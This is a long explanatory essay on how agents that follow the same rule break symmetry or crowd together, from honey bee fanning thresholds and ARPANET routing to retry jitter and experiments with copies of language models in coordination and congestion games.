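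Identical thresholds can cause overshooting. Suppose a nest of 200 workers warms by 1°C a minute when none of them fan. Each worker can cool it by 0.01°C a minute and decides once a minute whether to fan. If they all fan above 35°C and the nest is at 35.1°C, they cool it by 2°C while it warms by 1°C, so it falls to 34.1°C. They all stop, and a minute later it is back at 35.1°C. If their thresholds are instead spread evenly from 34°C to 36°C, about 110 workers fan at 35.1°C and the nest cools to 35°C, where 100 workers fan and exactly offset the warming.

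Researchers can test this idea by varying how many males a queen mates with. She normally mates with many, so her workers have different fathers. In *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004), Jones and colleagues compared such colonies with colonies in which all the workers had the same father. According to a Dutch adaptation, *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (2005), four queens had mated naturally, and the researchers had inseminated four others with sperm from one male each. They gave the colonies equal numbers of workers and equal amounts of brood, and measured nest temperatures for four weeks.

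Both groups averaged 35°C, but the temperature range was three times as wide in the colonies with one father. Temperatures ranged from 33.8°C to 36.2°C in those colonies and from 34.6°C to 35.4°C in the colonies with many fathers. When the researchers heated the surroundings to 40°C for an hour, the fluctuations in the single-father colonies were almost four times as large as in the others.

Jones and colleagues then used two colonies whose queens had each received sperm from five males. They raised the surrounding temperature from 25°C to 40°C in steps and used DNA to identify the fathers of the bees fanning at the entrance. In one colony, the daughters of two males hardly fanned, while the daughters of two others were very active. In the second colony, the five males' daughters shared the fanning more evenly.

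The experiments support the threshold explanation but do not isolate it. The first comparison involved only eight colonies, and the two groups differed in how the queens had been inseminated as well as in the number of fathers. Nobody gave two otherwise identical colonies different thresholds. Bees that rarely fanned at the entrance might have been cooling the nest in other ways, such as by evaporating water. Jones and colleagues call differences in thresholds "one reason" for the greater stability. The simulations in Graham, Myerscough and Jones's *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature* produced similar patterns, which shows that the mechanism could work.

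More diversity may stop helping at some point. In *Effects of Genetic Diversity on thermoregulation in Apis mellifera*, Foo (2011) studied naturally mated colonies with 20 to 37 fathers and found that the number of fathers did not predict how stable the temperature was. This is consistent with the earlier result because all of the colonies were already diverse.

Insects may also respond to one another. Garrison, Kleineidam and Weidenmüller (2018), in *Behavioral flexibility promotes collective consistency in a social insect*, tested 159 bumblebee workers alone and then in groups of ten. They heated artificial brood so that fanning barely cooled it, which meant any change in behaviour had to come from the company of other bees. Based on what the bees had done alone, 58% of each group should have fanned, but only 22% did.

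A bumblebee's threshold when alone also failed to predict whether she would fan in a group. Garrison and colleagues then formed four groups only from bees that had fanned in a group before. Just 30% of them fanned in each trial, and not always the same ones. Bumblebees therefore seem to hold back when others are present. Agents that choose at the same time, without seeing one another, cannot do this. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) also conclude that thresholds alone cannot explain how social insects divide their work.

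Honey bees might behave differently, since Garrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which they fanned more in groups than alone, though those bees had no brood to cool. The single-father colonies are useful here mainly because they show what happens when individuals become more alike. They are imperfect evidence about agents that share a rule but cannot communicate, because the workers are full sisters, not copies, and can sense one another.

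### One program in twelve robots

Robots that run the same program may still differ physically. *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots* (2023) describes a test of 12 Kilobots, small robots used in swarm experiments. The experimenters placed the robots in the same position under a projector and showed them the same light, but their sensors gave persistently different readings. If all 12 robots follow the rule "act when the reading exceeds the threshold" with the same threshold, some act and others do not.

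These manufacturing differences break symmetry without a random draw or a message, but a designer cannot count on them to be the right size. When the light level is far from the threshold, all the robots still make the same decision. If a change in light carried all of them past the threshold at once, small sensor errors would not prevent them from moving together.

Designers can spread the thresholds deliberately instead. In *Effects of Response Threshold Distribution on Dynamic Division of Labor*, Wu, Mathias and colleagues study simulated swarms that must divide work as demands change, and describe varied thresholds as a common way to stop agents from acting in step. Drawing thresholds uniformly at random is known to work well, according to *Analysis of Evolved Response Thresholds for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (2021), but it ignores the details of the particular task, so that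 study uses an evolutionary search to choose each agent's thresholds for four tasks. This approach fits the earlier bar calculation, where a group with the wrong mix of thresholds settled at an attendance of 70.

### How the ARPANET sent its traffic back and forth

Computers on a network can all follow exactly the same rule. In 1979, routers on the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the Internet, began using such a rule. Each router measured the delay on its own links over ten-second periods and reported the averages to all the others. Every router then sent its traffic along the path with the lowest total delay.

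This worked well under light loads, but under heavy loads the routers behaved like the drivers who followed the same travel bulletin. If two links connected the eastern and western halves of the network, traffic could swing from one link to the other with each new set of reports, overloading one while the other had spare capacity.

In 1989, the engineers Atul Khanna and John Zinky described a revised rule that the network had adopted two years earlier. The routers still chose the path with the lowest total metric, but a link's reported metric rose less steeply with traffic. A busy link's metric could be at most about three times that of an idle link of the same type, equivalent to a detour of two extra links. The new rule also averaged measurements over time and limited how much the metric could change between reports.

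The cap made the response gradual because routers at different positions on the network have different thresholds for leaving a busy link, although they all use the same rule. A router whose best alternative is one link longer leaves early, while one whose best alternative is four links longer stays however busy the link becomes.

Khanna and Zinky reported that the average round-trip delay fell by almost half between May and August 1987, while traffic grew by 13%. This compares one network before and after a change, so other changes may have contributed. However, their explanation closely matches the theory of gain, and the network is a good example of agents with a shared rule and a public history. The routers sent each other messages, but these described the state of the links, not what any router would do next.

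### When every client tries again at once

A single failure can synchronise a group. Suppose 10,000 programs, or *clients*, are using a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second. The server fails briefly, and all 10,000 requests fail at the same moment. The clients use the same software, which waits one second before trying again and doubles the wait after each further failure. Engineers call this *exponential backoff*.

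After one second, 10,000 requests arrive together. The server answers 1,000 and rejects the rest. Two seconds later, the other 9,000 clients try again, and another 1,000 succeed. The bursts shrink by only 1,000 each time, while the gaps between them double. The last 1,000 clients succeed after 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The server could have answered all 10,000 requests in ten seconds, but it is idle between bursts.

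This example understates the problem, because rejecting a request also takes processing time. If rejecting a request took a tenth as long as answering it, rejecting all 10,000 would take the server the full second. It would answer none of them, and the next burst would be just as large.

The remedy is for each client to add a random delay, called *jitter*. If each of the 10,000 clients picks a random moment in the next 20 seconds, about 500 requests arrive each second, with a standard deviation of about 22. The server almost certainly never reaches its limit, and every client has an answer within about 20 seconds.

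The right window depends on the number of clients, and no client has that number. A window of five seconds would bring 2,000 requests a second, twice what the server can handle. Combining jitter with backoff solves this problem. Each client first retries at a random moment in a short window, then doubles the window after each failure, so repeated failures spread the group out further. If only one client has failed, it waits only briefly.

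Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommended this combination in a 2019 article. He also warned that retries can multiply when services call one another. If a request passes through five layers and each layer tries three times, a failing database at the bottom can receive 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, requests. Jitter spreads these requests out but does not reduce their number, so he advised limiting retries as well, for instance by retrying at only one layer.

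A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows what can happen without jitter. According to Google's incident report, a faulty update crashed Service Control, a system that checks whether requests to Google's services are authorised. As copies of this program restarted in one of Google's larger regions without randomised exponential backoff, they overloaded the database they all used. Engineers had to limit how quickly the copies restarted, and full recovery in that region took up to about two hours and 40 minutes.

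The restarting programs are the closest of these cases to identical agents that cannot communicate. They run the same code, send each other no messages and record the same failure at the same moment. Their private histories are already alike, so they can act together without a public record.

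## Do copies of one AI model spread out or crowd together?

Copies of a language model resemble those restarting programs. They have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and their users often give them similar instructions. But a language model chooses its words partly at random. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls how varied the draws are. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely word, so copies that read the same text choose the same words, apart from differences caused by small computing errors. At higher temperatures the copies are more like people who each toss the same kind of coin, and how well this separates them depends on how evenly the model divides the probability among the options.

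### Coins that mostly land heads

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested one model by asking it 200 times for each of several random choices. The model answered 42 in 78% of cases when the range was 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of cases when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. Five other model families also had favourite numbers, though not always the same ones. Two copies of the first model would give the same number from 1 to 10 at least 94% of the time, compared with 10% for fair draws.

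Suppose 100 copies use the 85% coin to choose between two roads. If heads always means road A, about 85 of them take road A every day, so it is always crowded, even though the volatility is only 0.51, lower than for fair coins. If instead the favoured road depends on the public history, and each road is the favourite equally often, the volatility is much higher. For any given history, every copy's average score is +0.7 or −0.7, so the correlation between two copies is 0.7², or 0.49, and the volatility is 1 + 99 × 0.49, or about 50. Separate random draws therefore do little to steady a group if the odds are lopsided and change with the history.

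Models can draw more evenly in some formats. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of random choices, found that most models picked four-digit PINs almost uniformly, while their coin tosses could be nearly fair in one language and lopsided in another. A copy might therefore do better to draw a PIN and take road A if the PIN is below 5000. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can also get good random numbers by running code or by working through the steps of a number generator, though this takes extra computation. But programmers often fix a generator's starting value, or *seed*, to make their results repeatable, and if every copy writes the same seed into its code, every copy gets the same number.

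### The same branch name

Copies can also make the same choice when they have a huge range of options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that ran on the same model and started work on a computer game at the same time. Each had to name a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all run on the same model.

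In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. This result is weaker evidence about the effects of sameness than the branch names are, because even agents with quite different habits would have reason to submit requests more often if that helped them get ahead of the others.

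### Rewarding copies for being different

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated a habit of giving the same answer from a response to incentives. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a letter or a city. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second was rewarded for matching another subject of the same type, and a third was rewarded for differing from one.

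When rewarded for giving different answers, copies of a model spread out much less than people did. The copies matched 27% of the time, as often as two agents would if they chose evenly among about four answers. Pairs of people matched only 4% of the time, equivalent to choosing evenly among 25. The copies did respond to the reward for differing, since they matched less often than when they had no reason to match or differ. When rewarded for matching, copies gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people.

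The copies' written reasoning often showed that they understood the need for an obscure answer, but an answer that seems obscure to one copy may be the first obscure answer that another thinks of. Ballestero and colleagues ruled out a shortage of valid answers as the explanation for the matches. Copies matched less often when the instructions told them to write a long list of answers and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature also helped, but people did better than the copies even at extreme settings. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its reasoning much more than its choices.

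Pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies. Copies also matched less often when they were given different personas, which are descriptions of a person for the model to play. Both results suggest that copies match partly because they are so alike. But different models still matched more often than people did, so buying agents from several companies would not make them as varied as a group of people.

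### Knowing that the other player is a copy

Hofstadter's argument about superrational players should apply unusually well to copies, because they reason alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players ran the same model, then had them play one-shot games without communication. In the two-player games, each copy stated the probability of each action, and the experimenters calculated the expected payoff and scored it on a scale where 0 is the payoff in a symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst.

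Many models did well in games where both players gain by making the same choice. But in anti-coordination games, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 because their copies put most of the probability on the same action. They could have scored about 0 by stating the symmetric equilibrium probabilities. The copies only had to write down their probabilities, so poor random draws cannot explain the low scores. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that knowing they share an identity gives copies no way to decide which of them should do what.

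The two models that ran on companies' servers did much better. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games. The experimenters queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models probably used this existing difference to divide the actions. Without such a difference, two copies would have the same probabilities and, in theory, could differ at most half the time when there are two options.

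Giving copies different labels does not always help them choose differently. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies to collect eight balls within ten steps. A ball counted only if exactly one copy selected it. At temperature 0, the copies never finished the task, whether they had identical prompts or the labels "Leader" and "Follower". They kept choosing the same ball, and after each collision both switched to the same new one. If each had picked a ball at random, they would have chosen different balls on the first step seven times out of eight.

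Yuan and colleagues also tried having each copy predict what the other would do. This helped somewhat, but when the copies had to divide the balls, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time. The researchers got better results by telling each copy to work out how the team should divide the task and then take the part that matched its label. Across all the tasks in this test, including some where the copies had to choose the same target, success rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6% with this method. Labels work when the copies connect them to the same division of the work, which reasoning alike helps them do.

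### Ten agents and one hidden number

Repeated play gives copies more chances to separate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten agents to guess whole numbers from 0 to 50 that added up to a hidden number. Each agent didn't know how many others there were or what they had guessed, and learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low.

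Suppose the hidden number is 83. If all ten agents make the same guess, their total is always a multiple of ten, so it jumps from 80 when they guess 8 to 90 when they guess 9. To reach 83, three agents could guess 9 while the other seven guess 8, but an agent can't work out from the feedback which number to choose.

Riedl tested groups of copies from several models. With the plainest instructions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 11% of games, and most of its groups kept swinging between too high and too low. The larger Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 53%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60% and Qwen3 in 51%. Giving the agents different personas raised the success rate to 75% for Gemini and 71% for Qwen3, but GPT-4.1, the model in the main experiment, did not improve significantly. In earlier tests with GPT-4.1, a higher temperature raised the odds of success, and each additional agent reduced them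 by about 8%.

The prompts probably made the agents more alike by recommending a *binary search*, in which an agent keeps guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. This works for one person guessing a fixed number, but it misleads an agent whose feedback also depends on nine other guesses.

Qwen3 agents often identified the problem. Their reasoning included the word "oscillating", and some repeatedly went over the contradictory feedback without settling on a guess. Identifying the oscillation isn't enough for an agent to work out whether it should change its guess or leave that to another agent. Riedl got Qwen3 to answer more reliably by adding an instruction to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once, which is a simple form of inertia.

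### Too many visits to a very small bar

The experiments by Mori and Johnson are closer to Arthur's bar, but their groups had only three or four agents. In the main comparison, four agents shared a bar with room for two. If each tossed a fair coin, the bar would be overcrowded, with three or more agents, on 31.25% of nights. Groups of smaller models overcrowded it on 53.8% of nights, and groups of larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 72.5%.

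The larger models did worse partly because their agents went to the bar too often on average. On a crowded night at least three agents go, so if 72.5% of nights are crowded, average attendance is at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, which is above the bar's capacity of two. This holds however closely the agents' choices were correlated. Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models did worse because they reason alike and move together, but that cannot be the whole explanation.

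The runs with different personality prompts support the same conclusion. When three agents shared a bar with room for one, a group with optimistic prompts overcrowded it on 89% of nights, and a cautious group on 25%. Independent agents who each went on 80% of nights would overcrowd it about as often as the optimists did. Mori and Johnson's own measure of diversity also showed little correlation between the optimists' choices. Nearly all of these agents wanted to go nearly all the time, so they did not have to react together to overcrowd the bar.

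The difference between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs varied group size, capacity, personalities and the method of adding randomness as well as model size. Their results show that these agents did worse than coin flips, but not that greater capability was the reason.

### How many copies of a better model are too many?

A better model may help its user only while few others have it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this in the minority game, where agents on the smaller side win. A fraction *f* of the agents run a stronger model, and the rest run a weaker one.

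Suppose that after a particular history, each weaker agent chooses side A with probability ½ + *e*, where *e* measures how exploitable the weaker agents are. Each stronger agent notices this bias toward A and chooses side B with probability *q*, which measures its reliability. All agents choose independently.

Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. A weaker agent then has an average score of 2*e*, and a stronger one has an average score of −(2*q* − 1). The average over the whole group is

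2*e*(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*.

When this is positive, A is expected to have the majority, so the stronger agents are mostly on the winning side. When it is negative, there are so many of them on B that they turn it into the majority. The two pulls balance when

*f*\* = 2*e* / (2*e* + 2*q* − 1).

If *e* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, 60% of weaker agents choose A and 80% of stronger agents choose B. The threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. In a group of 1,000 with 100 stronger agents, the weaker agents put A ahead by 180 on average, and the stronger ones reduce that lead to 120. The stronger agents usually win because most of them choose the less crowded option. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, they average +0.6 a round and the weaker agents average −0.2. With 400 stronger agents, B is ahead by 120 on average, so the stronger agents average −0.6 and the weaker ones +0.2.

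The stronger agents could avoid this loss by dividing themselves between the sides. With 400 of them, the best division would give them an average of +0.3, still 0.5 more than the weaker agents. They could get close to this without talking if each replaced its choice with a fair coin toss slightly more than half the time. But how often they should toss the coin depends on how many copies are playing, and at a threshold of 25%, a group with 100 copies should not randomise.

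Chong and colleagues tested the theory in a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Every agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent choices and payoffs. Each run had 100 rounds, and they analysed the last 50. The table gives the stronger agents' average payoff minus the weaker agents'. The predictions use values of *e* and *q* estimated from the groups with zero or one stronger agent.

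| Stronger agents | Runs | Measured edge | Predicted if they all oppose the crowd | Predicted if they share any other rule | Predicted if they divide up well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 |

The stronger agents clearly did not divide up well, but the reversal with six of them does not show that they had predicted what the crowd would do. Six agents are a majority of 11, so if they share any rule that usually sends them to the same side, that side usually loses, even if the rule has nothing to do with what the weaker agents are doing. The "other rule" in the table is one such rule, and it picks the side opposite the crowd after only half of the histories.

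Testing a single stronger agent should help distinguish the explanations, since it can gain an edge only by anticipating the crowd's choices. Its measured edge of +0.11 matches the first explanation, but the standard error is 0.13, so the edge could easily be due to chance. The stronger agent also lost 0.13 a round on average, though the weaker agents lost more. Across the runs, stronger agents chose against the side the crowd favored 54% of the time, about midway between the 50% expected if their rule were unrelated to the crowd's and the 60% expected if they were anticipating its choices.

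The estimated threshold has the same weakness. With *e* = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737, the formula predicts a threshold of 14%, and the measured edge disappeared at about 13%. But the 95% range for the prediction is 7% to 25%, and the weaker crowd's lean was barely distinguishable from no lean. The pilot is better evidence that copies of the stronger model moved together than that they played the game well.

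Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number in some runs. The correlation between stronger agents' choices fell in two of the three mixed groups with more than one stronger agent, but the stronger agents did not regain their advantage. The agents seem to have made little use of the numbers. Stronger agents' choices matched the rule "choose A if the number is below one half" 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

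### Is capability or sameness to blame?

The pilot included groups that each ran on a single model. Eleven stronger agents lost 0.40 each per round, while 11 weaker ones lost 0.26, about what they would have lost by flipping fair coins. The correlation between the stronger agents' choices was 0.16, which gives a volatility of about 2.6, compared with 1.0 for the weaker group. This comparison is better controlled than Mori and Johnson's because the prompt and group size were the same, but it rests on two runs of one group and three of the other. The weaker model may have done better just because its choices were closer to random.

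*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to think that more capable models might behave more alike. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder was more strongly correlated between pairs of more capable models. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

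Ross and colleagues also point out that a larger group does not remove shared errors. Correlation between agents adds variance that does not average out, as in the earlier formula for volatility. In their data, the variance of the group's average was at least about half that of a single model, however large the group.

Acting alike sometimes helped in the simulated market. When the traders had accurate information, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. But when every trader read comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, a market made up entirely of language models had pricing errors five to seven times the baseline. Correcting a mispriced asset requires traders to push its price in the same direction, so similar agents do well if their shared information is right. Accurate information is not enough at the bar, because some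 agents have to stay home.

Some AI teams fail for other reasons. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams that had a separate agent for each user. In one test, the users' jobs drew on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 2% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent achieved 64% and 32%, respectively.

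These agents had different users and different jobs, and the single agent knew about all the jobs, so this may not be overcrowding, although it looks like it. In teams that could communicate, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Paliskara and colleagues link the low scores of larger teams to agents that never acted, late starts and money spent on jobs that nobody finished. Copies might share a habit of waiting for someone else to act, but the experiment does not isolate it.

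One study appears to favour identical agents. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) compared groups of seven agents competing for a resource with one to six places. With fewer than four places, groups of identical, non-learning agents overloaded the resource less often than groups of different models that learned. With four or more places, the mixed groups did better. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware".

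But Johnson calculated this result rather than running identical language models. He assumed that each agent chose independently at random, with exactly the right probability of going. That is a good rule for copies to share, but there is little sign that language models find it without help. In his calculations for identical agents that learned from their rewards, the agents could all move together, and they had the worst overload when places were scarce.

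There is therefore little evidence that stronger models make groups worse, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Riedl's larger models reached the hidden number far more often than the smallest one, and the two server-based models did best when Sinishaw and colleagues asked copies to choose differently from one another. Among the other models in that test, size did not predict success.

The evidence that sameness is harmful is stronger because some experiments varied it directly. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, pairing different models reduced matching. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), for two models, groups of nine copies completed more jobs when each copy received a different number, while giving all nine the same number did not reliably help. The model was equally capable in both cases.

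Being copies of one model can still hurt agents more when that model is more capable. In Chong and colleagues' formula, raising the stronger model's reliability from 0.8 to 0.95 while *e* stays at 0.1 lowers the threshold from 25% to about 18%. It also increases the stronger agents' disadvantage past the threshold from 0.8 to 1.1 a round. When the model is more reliable, more of its copies choose the side it predicts will win, so fewer copies are enough to make that side lose.

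## How do shared messages and private numbers change what AI agents do together?

A designer who can't change the model behind a group of agents can still change the text they read. Three researchers at the University of Tokyo tested how much changing the text matters in four papers released between August and November 2026. Because the same group ran all four studies, the results don't independently confirm one another.

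### The same crowd in a different format

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on an imaginary circle. Each round, every agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, move back or stay. Nobody asked the agents to gather or spread out. The software described the others' positions either with six summary numbers or with a histogram listing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle.

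Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini that read the summary gathered around one point in all 12 runs where their moves pulled them in the direction they chose. They gathered in none of the 24 matching runs with histograms. But when each move was large, copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gathered in all 12 runs with histograms and in none of the six with the summary.

The summary leaves out some detail, so these runs changed the information as well as its format. To test format alone, the researchers gave single GPT agents the same six numbers as plain text or as a table. On average this shifted 14.5% of the probability from one move to another, compared with 6.9% between repeated tests of the same text. They did not check whether such a shift would change what a whole group does. Still, the description seems to be part of an agent's decision rule, so two programmers who use the same model may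 give their agents different rules without meaning to.

### Four broadcasts about two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies congestion, which the circle did not have. In the experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commuted on two identical roads. A road used by *n* of the *N* drivers takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is 60 minutes if half the drivers use it and 100 if all of them do. Each agent saw which roads it had taken over the last five days and how long each trip took, along with a daily broadcast. It was also told to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

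The researchers compared four conditions in ten runs each. In the first, drivers received no report. In the second, they received both roads' travel times from the day before. In the third, they were told that one road was currently less crowded. In the fourth, they were told the same thing and warned that many drivers were expected to see the message and switch, so that road might become congested.

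| Broadcast | Drivers choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average travel time | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 96 minutes | Nearly everyone changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's times | 69% | 71 minutes | Swung between the roads, but less widely |
| Tip | 54% | 64 minutes | Stayed near an even split |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

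To see why the highest two times are so similar, let *p* be the share of drivers on one road. The average travel time that day is

*p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)².

Over many days, the average is therefore 60 minutes plus 160 times the mean squared deviation from an even split, measured as the fraction of drivers on one road. If 50 drivers each chose by an independent coin flip, this would add only 0.8 minutes. If 96% of drivers take the same road, it adds about 34 minutes, whether that road changes daily or stays the same.

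The agents with no report still moved together because each could work out the previous day's split from its own trip. The two travel times always add up to 120 minutes, so an agent whose trip took 66 minutes could infer that the other road took 54. On the second day of one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other. The next day, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road.

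Publishing the travel times steadied these agents but destabilized simulated drivers with a simple learning rule. Those drivers split almost evenly between the roads when they knew only their own travel times. With the published times, they swung from road to road, probably because their estimates had become similar.

### A warning that defeats itself

Suppose road A is crowded and road B is nearly empty. The broadcast recommends B but warns that others may switch to it. If each agent expects the others to switch, it stays on A. Hardly anyone switches, so the forecast is wrong, and the next day's broadcast is the same.

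This pattern is stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. With 47 drivers on A and three on B, the trip on A takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched alone would be the fourth on B and take 26.4 minutes, about 69 minutes less. Yet all ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. In similar runs with 20 agents, the few that reached the empty road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day, despite their quick trip.

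In one run with the warning, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the explanation, but a model's stated reason may not describe how it made its choice.

The groups reacted at once to a new message, so habit was not what kept them stuck. When the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times on day 31, at least 96% of agents moved to the empty road. At first this only shifted the congestion to that road, but in later weeks the average travel time fell to about 70 minutes. Replacing travel times with the warning made every agent avoid the recommended road the next morning.

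The warning did less harm, and could even help, when only some agents received it. The travel times below are for groups of 20 in which the other agents saw yesterday's times.

| Agents warned | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time in minutes | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

About 70% of agents that see the times choose the emptier road, while almost no warned agents do. If five of 20 agents are warned, roughly ten of the other 15 choose the emptier road, so the group splits nearly in half. This calculation predicts the best proportion of warned agents fairly well but understates the daily variation. It assumes each agent behaves as it would if the whole group had received the same message, but mixing the messages probably changed that behaviour.

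More information did not always help either. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's times to the tip, the average rose from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents followed the tip. Adding the times to the warning lowered the average from 95 to 86 minutes.

### How much depends on the model and the wording

Most other versions of the warning also trapped GPT-5.4 mini agents on one road, including a stronger one and one with invented road names. But one paraphrase, saying the recommended road "may not stay clear", led to a milder average of 83 minutes. The researchers also tested other models and settings. They counted a group as stuck if, on average, at least 75% of agents were on one road, the same road had the majority of agents for at least ten days in a row, and no more than 20% of agents switched each day.

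| Model | Took the recommended road after the tip | After the tip and warning | Stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 54% | 4% | With the warning |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 69% | 26% | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24% | 13% | No |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 35% | 19% | No |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 5% | 7% | With either message |

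"Reasoning" here means working through intermediate steps before answering. It helped GPT-5.4 mini after the warning, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default medium reasoning, got stuck even without a warning, apparently because the tip alone led it to predict a crowd. So reasoning about the other agents can relieve the congestion or cause it.

The "no" for Claude depends partly on the definition used. In three of its five runs with the warning, over 90% of agents were on one road on average, but slightly more than 20% switched each day.

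The warning added only about three minutes to the average trip for Claude and five for Gemini, because two effects partly offset each other. The warning pushed both models further from an even split on average, which added 12.5 and 10.7 minutes, but it also made them more consistent from day to day, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes. These effects can be separated because the mean squared deviation from an even split equals the square of the average deviation plus the variance around that average.

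Across models, the warning seems to make agents avoid the recommended road if they don't already. The tendency to get stuck carried over between models much less. All the agents were also told to think about other drivers, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

### People on the same roads

Twelve groups of 20 people played the game for 40 rounds. The six groups that saw yesterday's times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Both are about what a group of 20 would average by flipping coins. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning.

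Some people who saw the warning usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and these habits tended to persist from the first half to the second. Only 11 of 120 people took the road less than 10% of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents. Like the direct and contrary responders in the earlier experiment with students, people with opposite habits can balance a group, though this experiment does not prove that they did. The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect because the people could earn a bonus for short trips and their instructions did not tell them to consider how others might react.

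Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 mixed groups, all with the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones. The agents did not know that people were playing.

| AI agents among the 20 players | People taking the recommended road | People's average time | Agents' average time | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
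| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | – | 96 | 96 |

The agents almost never took the recommended road, so people had to fill it. In groups with five agents and 15 people, an even split required ten of the people (67%) to take that road, and 65% did. When 15 agents take one road, the split is 15 to 5 even if all five people take the other. The crowded road then takes 80 minutes and the other takes 40, for an average of 70. The actual groups averaged 71 minutes, so the people did nearly all they could to reduce congestion, and they gained the most from doing so.

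People seem to have learned this from their own trips. In the groups with 15 agents, 62% of people took the recommended road in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% did in rounds 31 to 40. They did not learn how many agents there were. When AI players made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the group, people's average guesses were 63%, 67% and 69%.

With ten agents, the average trip time is almost the same as in an all-human group, but the agents' trips take nine minutes longer than the people's. If the agents were driving on behalf of other people, those people would lose out by delegating.

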